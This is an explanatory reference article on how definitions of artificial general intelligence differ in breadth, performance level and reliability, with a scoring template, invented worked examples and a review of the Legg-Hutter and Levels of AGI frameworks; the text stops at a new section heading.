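# Definitions of artificial general intelligence: how broad and how consistent each requires a system to be, and how to score them

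## What definitions of AGI ask for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI system that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one job, such as reading zip codes or filtering spam. Beyond that contrast, definitions differ. METR's *AGI*, a short 2025 survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes the common definition as matching humans on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. But it also lists definitions based on $100 billion in profits or 10% growth of the world economy. One system could meet some of these definitions and not others, so a claim that AGI has arrived, or is ten years away, means little unless the speaker specifies a definition.

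### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technologies could destabilise relations between military powers. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in nearly any phase of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His test was whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not need to be conscious or work the way a brain does.

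AI researchers did not notice the paper. The term came back around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI and needed a title. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people, and that Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" by email. The alternative "Strong AI" implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about machines having minds. Goertzel also had reservations about the new term. He wrote that no real system is ever totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means outside abstract mathematics.

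Those reservations partly explain why no single definition took hold. The way the field grew is probably another reason. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel described a first workshop in 2006 and a first full conference in 2008, both deliberately neutral about which approach to take. Neutrality about methods doesn't require neutrality about the goal, but a community that welcomed logicians, cognitive modellers and mathematicians of induction on equal terms had little reason to settle on one test of success.

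The word can also imply praise or blame. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described the term as an attempt to return to AI's original aim after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, heard it as an insult to everyone doing that work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats "intelligence" as what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called a contested concept, meaning that rival parties know they use it differently and each turns the dispute to its own advantage.

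According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), early uses of the term AGI covered anything a human could do, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed this to tasks a person could do at a computer, and later to only the economically valuable ones. Companies had adopted the term by then, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that they tend to conflate their definitions with the features of their own best models. Jasmine Sun's timeline, *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, sorts definitions by whether they concern how a system thinks, whether it can learn unfamiliar tasks, how well it performs, or what it does to society.

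### Two workers and ten duties

Most of these definitions combine a few separate requirements in one sentence. To see how they differ, suppose an office job has ten duties. Ana does nine of them perfectly but cannot do the tenth at all. Tom can do all ten, but he fails one try in five at each.

*Breadth* is how wide a range of tasks a definition requires a system to cover. In the job example, it is how many duties the job description lists and how different they are. *Performance level* is how well the worker must do each duty, usually relative to other people, such as the median holder of the post or the best one in the country. *Consistency across abilities* requires that the worker does no duty far worse than the rest, which is true of Tom but not of Ana. *Consistency across attempts*, or reliability, requires the worker to succeed on a high share of repeated tries at the same kind of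 duty. Ana meets this requirement on her nine duties, while Tom fails it on all ten of his.

Which of them is better depends on how the employer scores their work. If each tries every duty once, Ana gets nine right and Tom gets eight on average. If the office needs all ten done correctly in a day, Ana never manages it, while Tom does on about 11% of days (0.8¹⁰, assuming his failures are independent). If a colleague can take over the tenth duty, Ana is the obvious choice, because everyone knows in advance which duty she will fail, whereas somebody has to check all of Tom's work.

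The employer could also remove the tenth duty from the job description. Ana would then have a perfect record without having learned anything. Similarly, when physical tasks dropped out of definitions of AGI, weakness at those tasks stopped counting against a system. A score for consistency across abilities is therefore meaningless without stating how broad a range of abilities it covers.

Two careful judges can apply the same definition of AGI to the same system and disagree if the definition is vague. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has this problem, because people differ by education, culture and access to tools, and the phrase doesn't specify the tasks or the resources allowed. In 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in the model GPT-4. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people in the debate that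 followed largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

(The vocabulary in the literature is no help here. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) marks several popular definitions "Not Consistent", and means that the definitions contradict themselves by treating human cognition as general. That has nothing to do with how steadily a system performs.)

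### Toner's argument

People can also disagree because they hold different definitions and do not say so. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes to this much of the confusion over whether AGI is here, near or possible at all. A 2026 essay by Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discusses why this causes so much trouble now, even though the definitions have differed for twenty years.

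Toner's argument starts from the differences between definitions. Some require a system to match humans, others to exceed them; some cover all tasks, others only cognitive ones; some say "most" where others say "all"; some are about valuable work, others about learning efficiently. Because AI has improved unevenly, there may be long gaps between the dates on which different definitions are met. Had it improved evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, or from preschooler to PhD, one system would have met them all at roughly the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept. It was clear enough to be useful when AI was far from it, but today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

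A system has a *jagged profile* when it is far above humans at some tasks and far below them at others. Ethan Mollick and his co-authors introduced the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, describes a group of 2024 models that answered about half the questions on a PhD-level science test but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Such examples become outdated. Hard mathematics was a well-known weakness until recently, as Mollick noted in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* (2025), and is now a strength.

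Whether the overall pattern goes stale too is one crux of the argument. Toner gives four reasons to expect it to last:

- Training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and much less well for something like planning an event.
- Some jobs depend on context that nobody can paste into a model, such as knowing which official to phone when the guidance is out of date.
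- Some settings contain adversaries who want the system to fail.
- Physical work lags behind cognitive work, and many desk jobs have a physical part.

People on the other side expect AI to take over AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Toner concedes that they might be right.

Measurement does not yet settle the question. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) express each score as a distance from the human average, z = (model score − human mean) / human standard deviation, and measure a model's jaggedness as the spread of its z-values. A model that is equally far above humans, or equally far below them, on every task has a spread of zero and counts as smooth. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a z of 1.99 on a mathematics competition and −1.02 on visual puzzles, a spread of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini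 3 Pro, looks smoother, with z-values of 2.29 and 0.47 and a spread of 0.91.

This is weak evidence that jaggedness is fading, because it rests on only two tasks, which Morris and colleagues chose to illustrate the method. The competition has just 15 questions, so even a perfect score gives a z of only 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2 of them right. Its score on the stronger task had almost no room to rise, while its score on the weaker task had plenty, so the spread would have shrunk even if the model's real mathematical ability had risen sharply.

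### Which definitions come apart

If Toner is right, we should be able to name a system that meets one definition and fails another for some pairs of definitions, but find this hard for other pairs. The table applies this test to wordings from her list, Sun's timeline and METR's survey.

| Pair of definitions | A system that would separate them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every human task, physical ones included / cognitive tasks only | Handles any desk job, cannot fix a car | Apart; "cognitive" comes first |
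| Most cognitive tasks (Google DeepMind) / all human cognitive capabilities (Demis Hassabis, its chief executive) | Strong nearly everywhere, but forms no lasting memories | Apart; "most" comes first |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) / efficient learning of new skills (the researcher François Chollet) | Knows most jobs from training but learns slowly; or learns fast and knows no trade yet | Apart, in either order |
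| As capable as humans at most cognitive tasks / $100 billion in profits | Very capable, but free to use; or a narrow product with huge sales | Apart, in either order |
| Most professions at a typical human's level (Müller and Bostrom, 2014) / most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Covers many small professions and few of the large, well-paid ones | Close together |
| Any operation that needs a human mind (Gubrud) / all human cognitive capabilities (Hassabis) | Lacks only abilities that no industrial or military operation uses | Close together |

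The pairs of definitions that stay close cover roughly the same tasks and have roughly the same tolerance for gaps. "Most professions" and "most valuable work" both allow some weak areas, to about the same extent. Gubrud's and Hassabis's definitions allow almost none, so the same last weakness would keep a system from meeting either one. The second row shows that a difference in tolerance alone can separate a pair. Coey describes the same split among observers in *On Jaggedness*. Those who judge AI by its worst performance see slow progress, since every model so far makes basic mistakes somewhere, while those who judge it by its best see fast progress.

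*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system could qualify under an economic definition while lacking autonomous pursuit of goals. OpenAI's charter definition includes the words "highly autonomous", so it would exclude some systems that an otherwise identical definition would include.

A system that meets some definitions of AGI will also meet others. Any system with all human cognitive capabilities can also do most cognitive tasks, and presumably learns new skills efficiently, since people do. A system that meets the strictest cognitive definition therefore meets the looser ones too, so all of them give the same result. It is not known how long systems will meet only the looser ones. Definitions that depend on profits or physical work don't fit this ordering, and could be met long before or long after the strictest cognitive definition.

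Toner's starting premise needs qualifying, because AI would have met different definitions at different times even if it had progressed evenly across abilities. A system equally good at everything would still have to climb from the level of the average adult to that of the top 1%, which is about 2.3 standard deviations. The average z rose by 0.89 between the two Gemini models, and at that pace the climb would take two to three model generations, though a rate from two benchmarks gives only a sense of scale. Profits depend on customers as well as on capability. Tom is equally good at all ten duties, but he would pass a definition that requires a worker to be able to do the job and fail one that requires him to do it dependably. Jaggedness is probably the biggest reason why systems today meet some definitions and not others, but unreliability would have the same effect even if all their abilities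 were level.

Public statements about AGI are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Toner cites serious people who declared in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had been achieved, and others who put it a decade or more away. Some of that disagreement could come from different beliefs about what the systems can do rather than from different definitions, and nobody can tell which without knowing what each speaker meant. Toner advises dropping the term and naming a concrete milestone, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. That is good advice for a speaker, but a milestone also needs a written definition, because "fully automated" raises the same questions about range and dependability as "general" does.

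Each of these definitions is scored in the same order. The scorer first writes out the definition in full, including its tasks, its comparison group and its tolerance for gaps, and then scores its breadth. Next, the scorer rates consistency across abilities and consistency across attempts separately, because Ana and Tom fail different ones. The scorer then places the definition beside others on a scale, gives the same text to a second scorer and checks whether their scores agree. After that, the definition can be used in a forecast, a contract or a claim that a system has reached AGI.

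## Writing a definition out in full

A one-line definition of AGI leaves out most of what a scorer needs to apply it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. So the first step is to write down every choice, including any that the definition's author left open.

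### A template

Most definitions that concern what a system can do fit this sentence:

> On at least a share **q** of the tasks in set **T**, weighted by **w**, the system reaches the level of comparison group **h** with success probability at least **r**, under conditions **c**.

The notation is this reference's own and is not standard. The conditions c cover time, cost, tools, training and supervision. For each task i, let pᵢ be the probability that the system reaches the level of h on a fresh try under those conditions, and let wᵢ be the task's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The system meets the definition if

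Σ wᵢ · 1[pᵢ ≥ r] ≥ q

where 1[pᵢ ≥ r] equals 1 if the system is dependable enough at task i and 0 if it isn't. In words, add up the weights of the tasks the system passes and compare the total with q.

Whether Ana or Tom passes depends on the values of q and r. If their ten duties have equal weight, only Ana passes with q = 0.9 and r = 0.95, and only Tom passes with q = 1 and r = 0.8.

### The choices open for each parameter

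**Task set (T).** A written definition has to state the range of tasks and whether the list of tasks can change. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can list every task a general system could do, so a test should be a "living benchmark" with an agreed way of adding tasks. *Definitional alignment* gives its lowest mark for generality to definitions that let a claimant pick the tasks after seeing how the system performs. These positions are compatible if the testers, not the claimant, add tasks under a rule they published beforehand.

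**Share (q).** *Pathways to AGI* contrasts Microsoft's description of AGI, which mentions "all tasks", with OpenAI's, which says "most". "All" is useful because a single failure refutes the claim, but that failure could be on an obscure task. "Most" avoids this problem but could mean 51% or 95%. Morris and colleagues declined to pick a number. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent.

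**Comparison group (h).** *Pathways to AGI* notes that "human level" could refer to the best human at each task, a random one or an average one. The choice hardly matters for writing a polite email, but it matters a lot for translating from Finnish, because the median adult in the world cannot do it at all and a system with a basic dictionary would do better. A definition that includes specialised tasks but uses the median adult as the comparison therefore requires very little on those tasks.

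Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. They set "Competent" at the 50th percentile of that group, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. The right comparison depends on the purpose. The median adult is closest to what people ordinarily mean by human-level, and works well for tasks that most adults can do. The trained worker is the right comparison for questions about jobs, since an employer would otherwise hire one. The best expert suits questions about whether AI will make discoveries that people can't, although the best surgeon and the best translator are different people, so matching the best expert in every field is more than any one person could do. The scorer should also note whether the system has to match the group or beat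 it.

**Success probability (r).** Authors forget this parameter most often. Of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues review, only cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's mentions reliability, which he wants to be comparable to human intelligence or better. He gives no number, but he does give a way to find one, by measuring how often people succeed at the same tasks.

**Conditions (c).** One of the two conditions that cause most of the disputes is whether the system must be able to do the work or must already be doing it somewhere. Morris and colleagues favour ability, because deployment also depends on laws, ethics and public acceptance. If a country banned AI doctors, a definition based on deployment would postpone AGI there without any change in the technology. However, *Definitional alignment* notes that feasibility is hard to establish without deployment. Morris and colleagues'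 own example supports this worry. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in principle but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that got the best results. Ability still seems better to measure, provided the test uses ordinary operators and realistic work.

The other dispute is whether the system may wait for prompts or must direct itself. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, on six levels from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control. *Definitional alignment* accepts either position and marks a definition down only for not stating one. I think that omission is a serious gap in a definition about replacing workers, because a large part of many jobs is deciding what to do next.

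A full definition should list the permitted tools on a separate line. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, describes a model that answers well with a search database and makes things up without it, and argues that the score measured the database. But people use tools at work too, as an accountant uses a spreadsheet, so the fairest rule is probably to give both the system and the people it is compared with the tools they would normally have, and to list those tools. Some survey definitions of machine intelligence require the machine to be cheaper than a human worker, while most other definitions don't mention cost.

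### Two definitions, slot by slot

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gubrud's 1997 definition requires systems to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. In the table, "stated" means the text addresses the parameter, even if loosely. "Implied" means the text suggests one reading without stating it, and "blank" means the text gives no basis for choosing between readings.

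| Parameter | OpenAI Charter | Gubrud |
|---|---|---|
| q, share | Stated: "most" | Stated: "essentially any" |
| T, task set | Stated: economically valuable work | Stated: industrial and military operations that need a human mind |
| w, weights | Implied: by economic value | Blank |
| h, comparison group | Implied: the people who do the work now | Implied: the person whom the system would replace |
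| r, success probability | Blank | Blank |
| c, supervision | Stated: "highly autonomous" | Implied: works in place of a human |
| c, able or deployed | Blank | Stated: "usable" |
| c, tools | Blank | Implied: direct access to databases and processors |
| c, time, cost, training | Blank | Time implied by brain-like speed; cost and training blank |

The word "outperform" doesn't settle r for the Charter. Suppose an accountant gets 95% of tax returns right and takes a day over each, while a system gets 80% right and takes a second. The system produces far more correct returns per day but is less accurate on each return. The Charter doesn't specify which comparison counts, so it doesn't specify how often the system may fail. Its only probability appears in OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI. The Charter gives "a better-than-even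 chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but this is the chance that the rival's project succeeds, not how often the resulting system gets a task right.

Gubrud's "usable" comes closer, since a pilot who crashed one flight in five would not be usable. But an error rate that rules out a pilot could be acceptable in an analyst who sorts intelligence reports, and Gubrud's examples include both jobs. He also notes that a computer would work without distraction or fatigue, though this concerns stamina. A scorer still can't choose between 90% and 99.99%, so r is blank here too.

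The blank for Gubrud's weights matters less. If q is exactly 1, a system has to pass every task with any weight, so the sizes of the weights make no difference, and Gubrud's "essentially any" is close to that. His definition also requires a system to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. The template has no slot for this requirement, because it concerns how the system is built rather than what it can do. The scorer should write it underneath as an extra condition. Morris and colleagues think such conditions are unnecessary for AGI, but the requirement is part of Gubrud's definition, and a score that leaves it out is for a different definition.

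Copying the author's exact words into the table is useful. *Definitional alignment* rates the Charter "partial" on all five of the paper's criteria, but gives two reasons for the autonomy rating. Its main discussion treats the Charter's position on autonomy as unstated, while its appendix says that the Charter names autonomy without a verifiable condition. The second reason is correct, because the Charter's definition begins with "highly autonomous".

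OpenAI's other statements do not supply the missing details. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever, two of the company's founders, wrote "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems", which sounds like a weaker condition. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without specifying a set of tasks. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

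It is also unclear whether the Charter's tasks include physical work, which the text does not exclude. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can stop building robots without changing its definition of AGI.

### How "most work" depends on the weights

The table describes an invented economy with 1,000 workers in five occupations. The last column gives the share of tries on which some AI system does better than the median worker in that occupation.

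| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | System outperforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 50 | $40,000 | $2.0 million | 98% |
| Accountants | 100 | $80,000 | $8.0 million | 95% |
| Programmers | 200 | $120,000 | $24.0 million | 85% |
| Nurses | 250 | $50,000 | $12.5 million | 40% |
| Drivers | 400 | $30,000 | $12.0 million | 10% |

Take "most" to mean more than half, and set r at 0.8. The system then passes as a translator, an accountant and a programmer.

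- Counting occupations, it covers 3 of 5, or 60%, and meets the definition.
- Counting workers, it covers 350 of 1,000, or 35%, and fails.
- Counting pay, it covers $34.0 million of $58.5 million, or 58%, and meets the definition.

The Charter's phrase "economically valuable" favours counting pay, but somebody who cares about unemployment would naturally count workers.

Counting occupations also makes the result depend on how a statistician divides up jobs. If the classification separates bus drivers from lorry drivers, the system covers 3 of 6 occupations, which is no longer most. Measuring by pay has a different problem, because using the system can change how much jobs pay. If companies start using it and programmers' pay halves as a result, total pay falls to $46.5 million, of which the system's three occupations make up $22.0 million, or 47%. The system would then no longer count as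 AGI, even though it had lost no ability.

The remedy is to fix the weights as of a date before the system arrives. *Definitional alignment* cites forecasting work that does something similar by setting its threshold at AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone adopts it. This threshold specifies q, dates the task set and measures ability rather than deployment, but it does not specify r.

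Giving every ability equal weight is not neutral, as Reynolds argues about a 2025 test battery that gives ten mental abilities 10% each, so that high speed can make up for a complete inability to store new memories. He proposes weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in humans. But his illustrative weights give memory storage only 7%. A system that is perfect except that it can't store new memories would score 93 with his weights and 90 with equal ones, so his change makes the problem slightly worse. Weights only determine how many points a failure loses, so making an ability indispensable takes a separate requirement for consistency across abilities.

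### Scoring a blank as an interval

When a definition leaves a parameter blank, the scorer should work out the result under both the most lenient and the strictest reading, and report both. Each reading must be defensible from the author's text, because otherwise every range would cover all possible results.

The Charter's comparison group is a good example because experienced readers have disagreed about it. *Definitional alignment* reads "outperform humans" as work at or above human level, which a system could satisfy by matching the median worker. Morris and colleagues place the same definition at "Exceptional", the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The interval for h therefore runs from the 50th percentile to the 99th. Reporting both ends is better than reporting a midpoint near the 75th, since neither source uses the midpoint and nothing suggests that OpenAI does.

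The same method works for judging a system. In the invented economy, we leave both r and w blank. The table gives the share of work the system covers under each combination of readings.

| Success probability | By occupation | By workers | By pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | 60% | 35% | 58% |
| r = 0.9 | 40% | 15% | 17% |
| r = 0.99 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The interval is 0–60%, which includes the 50% mark, so the definition does not settle whether this system is AGI. But filling one of the two blanks may be enough to get an answer. The system fails with any of the three weightings if the author requires r to be at least 0.9, and it fails at every r in the table if the author says to count workers. Raising the comparison group above the median worker could only lower the figures. Intervals therefore help the scorer work out what to ask the author, and sometimes they show that a blank makes no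 difference.

Raising q, h or r always makes a definition stricter, so the scorer can combine the lowest values to get the mildest reading and the highest to get the strictest. The effect of changing the weights depends on the system, so the scorer has to calculate the result for each weighting. Counting occupations is the mildest reading for the system above, but for a system that could replace only nurses and drivers it would be the strictest, at 40%, compared with 42% by pay and 65% by workers. Reynolds similarly asks AI companies to publish the score with equal weights beside the range of scores that other defensible weights produce.

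### Whether the scorer has replaced the definition

Writing a definition out in full can substitute the scorer's definition for the author's. In a small example, *Definitional alignment* uses "at or above human level" where OpenAI's Charter uses "outperform", so a system exactly as good as its human colleagues would meet the first definition but not the second. METR avoided this problem by quoting the Charter and giving its own definition separately. Under METR's definition, AI must take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on difficult projects that take months.

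The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for deliberately replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. He thought the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. A scorer who sets r at 0.9 for the Charter is doing explication, which is legitimate as long as the scorer presents the result as their own. A scorer who reports an interval changes the definition less, because the interval covers every reading the text allows.

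This only partly answers the objection, because choosing the ends of an interval takes judgment, so the scorer should record the words that support each end. The template also favours definitions about performance. A definition about learning efficiently fits only if T consists of unfamiliar tasks and c limits the practice allowed, and its author might feel that this misses the point.

Some authors also leave blanks on purpose. The Charter is a mission statement, and OpenAI writes that it will work out the specifics of its promise to help a rival in case-by-case agreements. Leaving r blank is workable in a mission statement but not in a contract that depends on AGI, because somebody eventually has to rule on whether a system qualifies. According to *Definitional alignment*, public reporting indicates that OpenAI alone was to make the initial determination of AGI under its 2019 partnership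 with Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration, and in April 2026 they made their remaining payments independent of technological milestones. If the panel had had to apply the Charter's sentence to a system like the one above, its ruling would have depended on the weighting and success probability it chose.

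## Scoring breadth

The task set T determines how broad a definition is. Some definitions include every problem a computer could pose, others the tasks people do, and others tasks the system has never practised. A few add tasks that require a body. A system can be broad under one definition and narrow under another, so the scorer has to know which task set the definition uses.

### All computable environments

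*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) has the broadest task set in the literature. It compares psychologists' definitions of intelligence, condenses them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns that definition into a formula.

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good learner would notice and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern.

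The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

where:

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next action after everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
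- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a fixed computer called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average, and the weights raise its score for that.

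Suppose only three environments existed. "Repeat" rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time, "Alternate" for switching between two buttons, and "Chess" for winning at chess. The program lengths and rewards in the table are invented, and real chess would need a much longer program.

| Environment | K (bits) | Weight | Reward, simple learner | Reward, chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
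| Repeat | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Alternate | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 6 | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.1/64 = 0.277, and the chess program scores 0.053. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic agent that only keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded, because that agent would find something to exploit in almost any environment. Deep Blue would need reprogramming if the rules of chess changed, while Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

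However, the score gives simpler tasks more weight, so an agent that can do fewer things can score higher. An agent that is perfect at Repeat and useless at the rest scores 0.25, while one that is perfect at both Alternate and Chess scores only 0.14. The two button games carry 96% of the total weight. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the measure for giving the simplest problems so much weight. Tasks people care about, such as preparing a tax return, get almost no weight, because they take far more bits to describe than a button game and every ten extra bits cut a task's weight about a thousandfold.

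Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with a very high score would have to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. That is probably right, but such an agent could still fail at all office work. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but raises a more basic objection to the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights.

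Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating Υ by generating random programs that describe environments, running the agent in each, and weighting its scores by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness accept that the original is only a theoretical definition and unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

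The score also depends on the reference machine. If we switch to a machine with chess built in, Chess might take 1 bit, Alternate 5 and Repeat 6. The chess program would then score 0.505 and the learner 0.081, though neither has changed. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

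In theory, the choice of reference machine matters even more. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. The proof uses a machine that gives most of the weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows one chosen policy but permanently stops giving rewards once it deviates. Another machine gives a score near zero to AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on its own machine. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, and nobody would pick one in good faith, but there is no agreed test of which machines are natural. Requiring that a machine's programs translate easily into those of an accepted machine leaves open which machine to accept.

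*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes its use of their measure as "not literal". The report uses the measure to argue that intelligence is a continuum without sharp steps. It adds that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the measure more relevant, but somebody would have to decide which tasks to include.

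Genewein and colleagues use a different definition for AGI, median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They need one because the formula sets no threshold for AGI. In the template's terms, it specifies T and w exactly but not the comparison group h. In 2007, Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might not be far behind humans.

### A range of human tasks

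The definition that Genewein and colleagues use comes from the *Levels of AGI* paper by Morris and colleagues, which also supplied the percentiles in the template. The paper draws six principles from the nine definitions it reviews:

1. Judge what a system can do, and ignore how it does it or whether it is conscious.
2. Require both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
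4. Require the ability to do the tasks, but not deployment.
5. Test on realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to grade automatically.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI, and not only an endpoint.

Principles 2 and 6 lead to a grid. Its rows are levels of performance. Its two columns are for narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The examples in the table are the paper's own, from 2023.

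| Level | Human comparison | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
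| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

These placements are now out of date. Morris and colleagues put the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1 because they were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks, including mathematics. Genewein and colleagues write that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI.

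The paper defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, so a scorer has to pick a level before measuring breadth. Suppose a system takes a benchmark of 100 tasks and is at least Emerging on 95, at least Competent on 60, at least Expert on 25 and Exceptional on 5. Its breadth is 95%, 60%, 25% or 5%, depending on the level, and a scorer should report all four numbers.

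This system's AGI level depends on the share q. It is a Competent AGI if more than half the tasks is enough, but only an Emerging AGI if q is 90%. Morris and colleagues expect q to be very high, but they also write that a system that passes the majority of the benchmark can be treated as general for practical purposes, so their text supports both readings. They leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory regardless of the total.

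In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to treating generality as binary, because it comes in degrees. This is a fair criticism of the two columns, but less so of the definition behind them, since a range of tasks can be broad or narrow to any degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five grades of generality above zero and apply them to four systems.

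| Grade | Range of tasks | Systems given this grade |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
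| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

The grades work well at the bottom of the scale but are less useful near the top. Morris and colleagues would put AlphaGo and a fully self-driving car in the same narrow column, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the car a higher grade because driving combines many related tasks. But G.3 covers systems that handle anywhere from a few domains to just under half of them, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets the same grade as ChatGPT-3.5, even though Claude could also operate a computer. Most definitions of AGI fall in G.4 or G.5.

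A scorer has to fill two gaps. Whether a system covers a "majority" of domains depends on how the scorer divides them up, and the same is true of a majority of occupations. The grades also use "master" for G.1 and "operate successfully" for G.4 without specifying a performance level for either. A usable score has to include that level, as in "G.4 at Competent".

### Tasks the system was not prepared for

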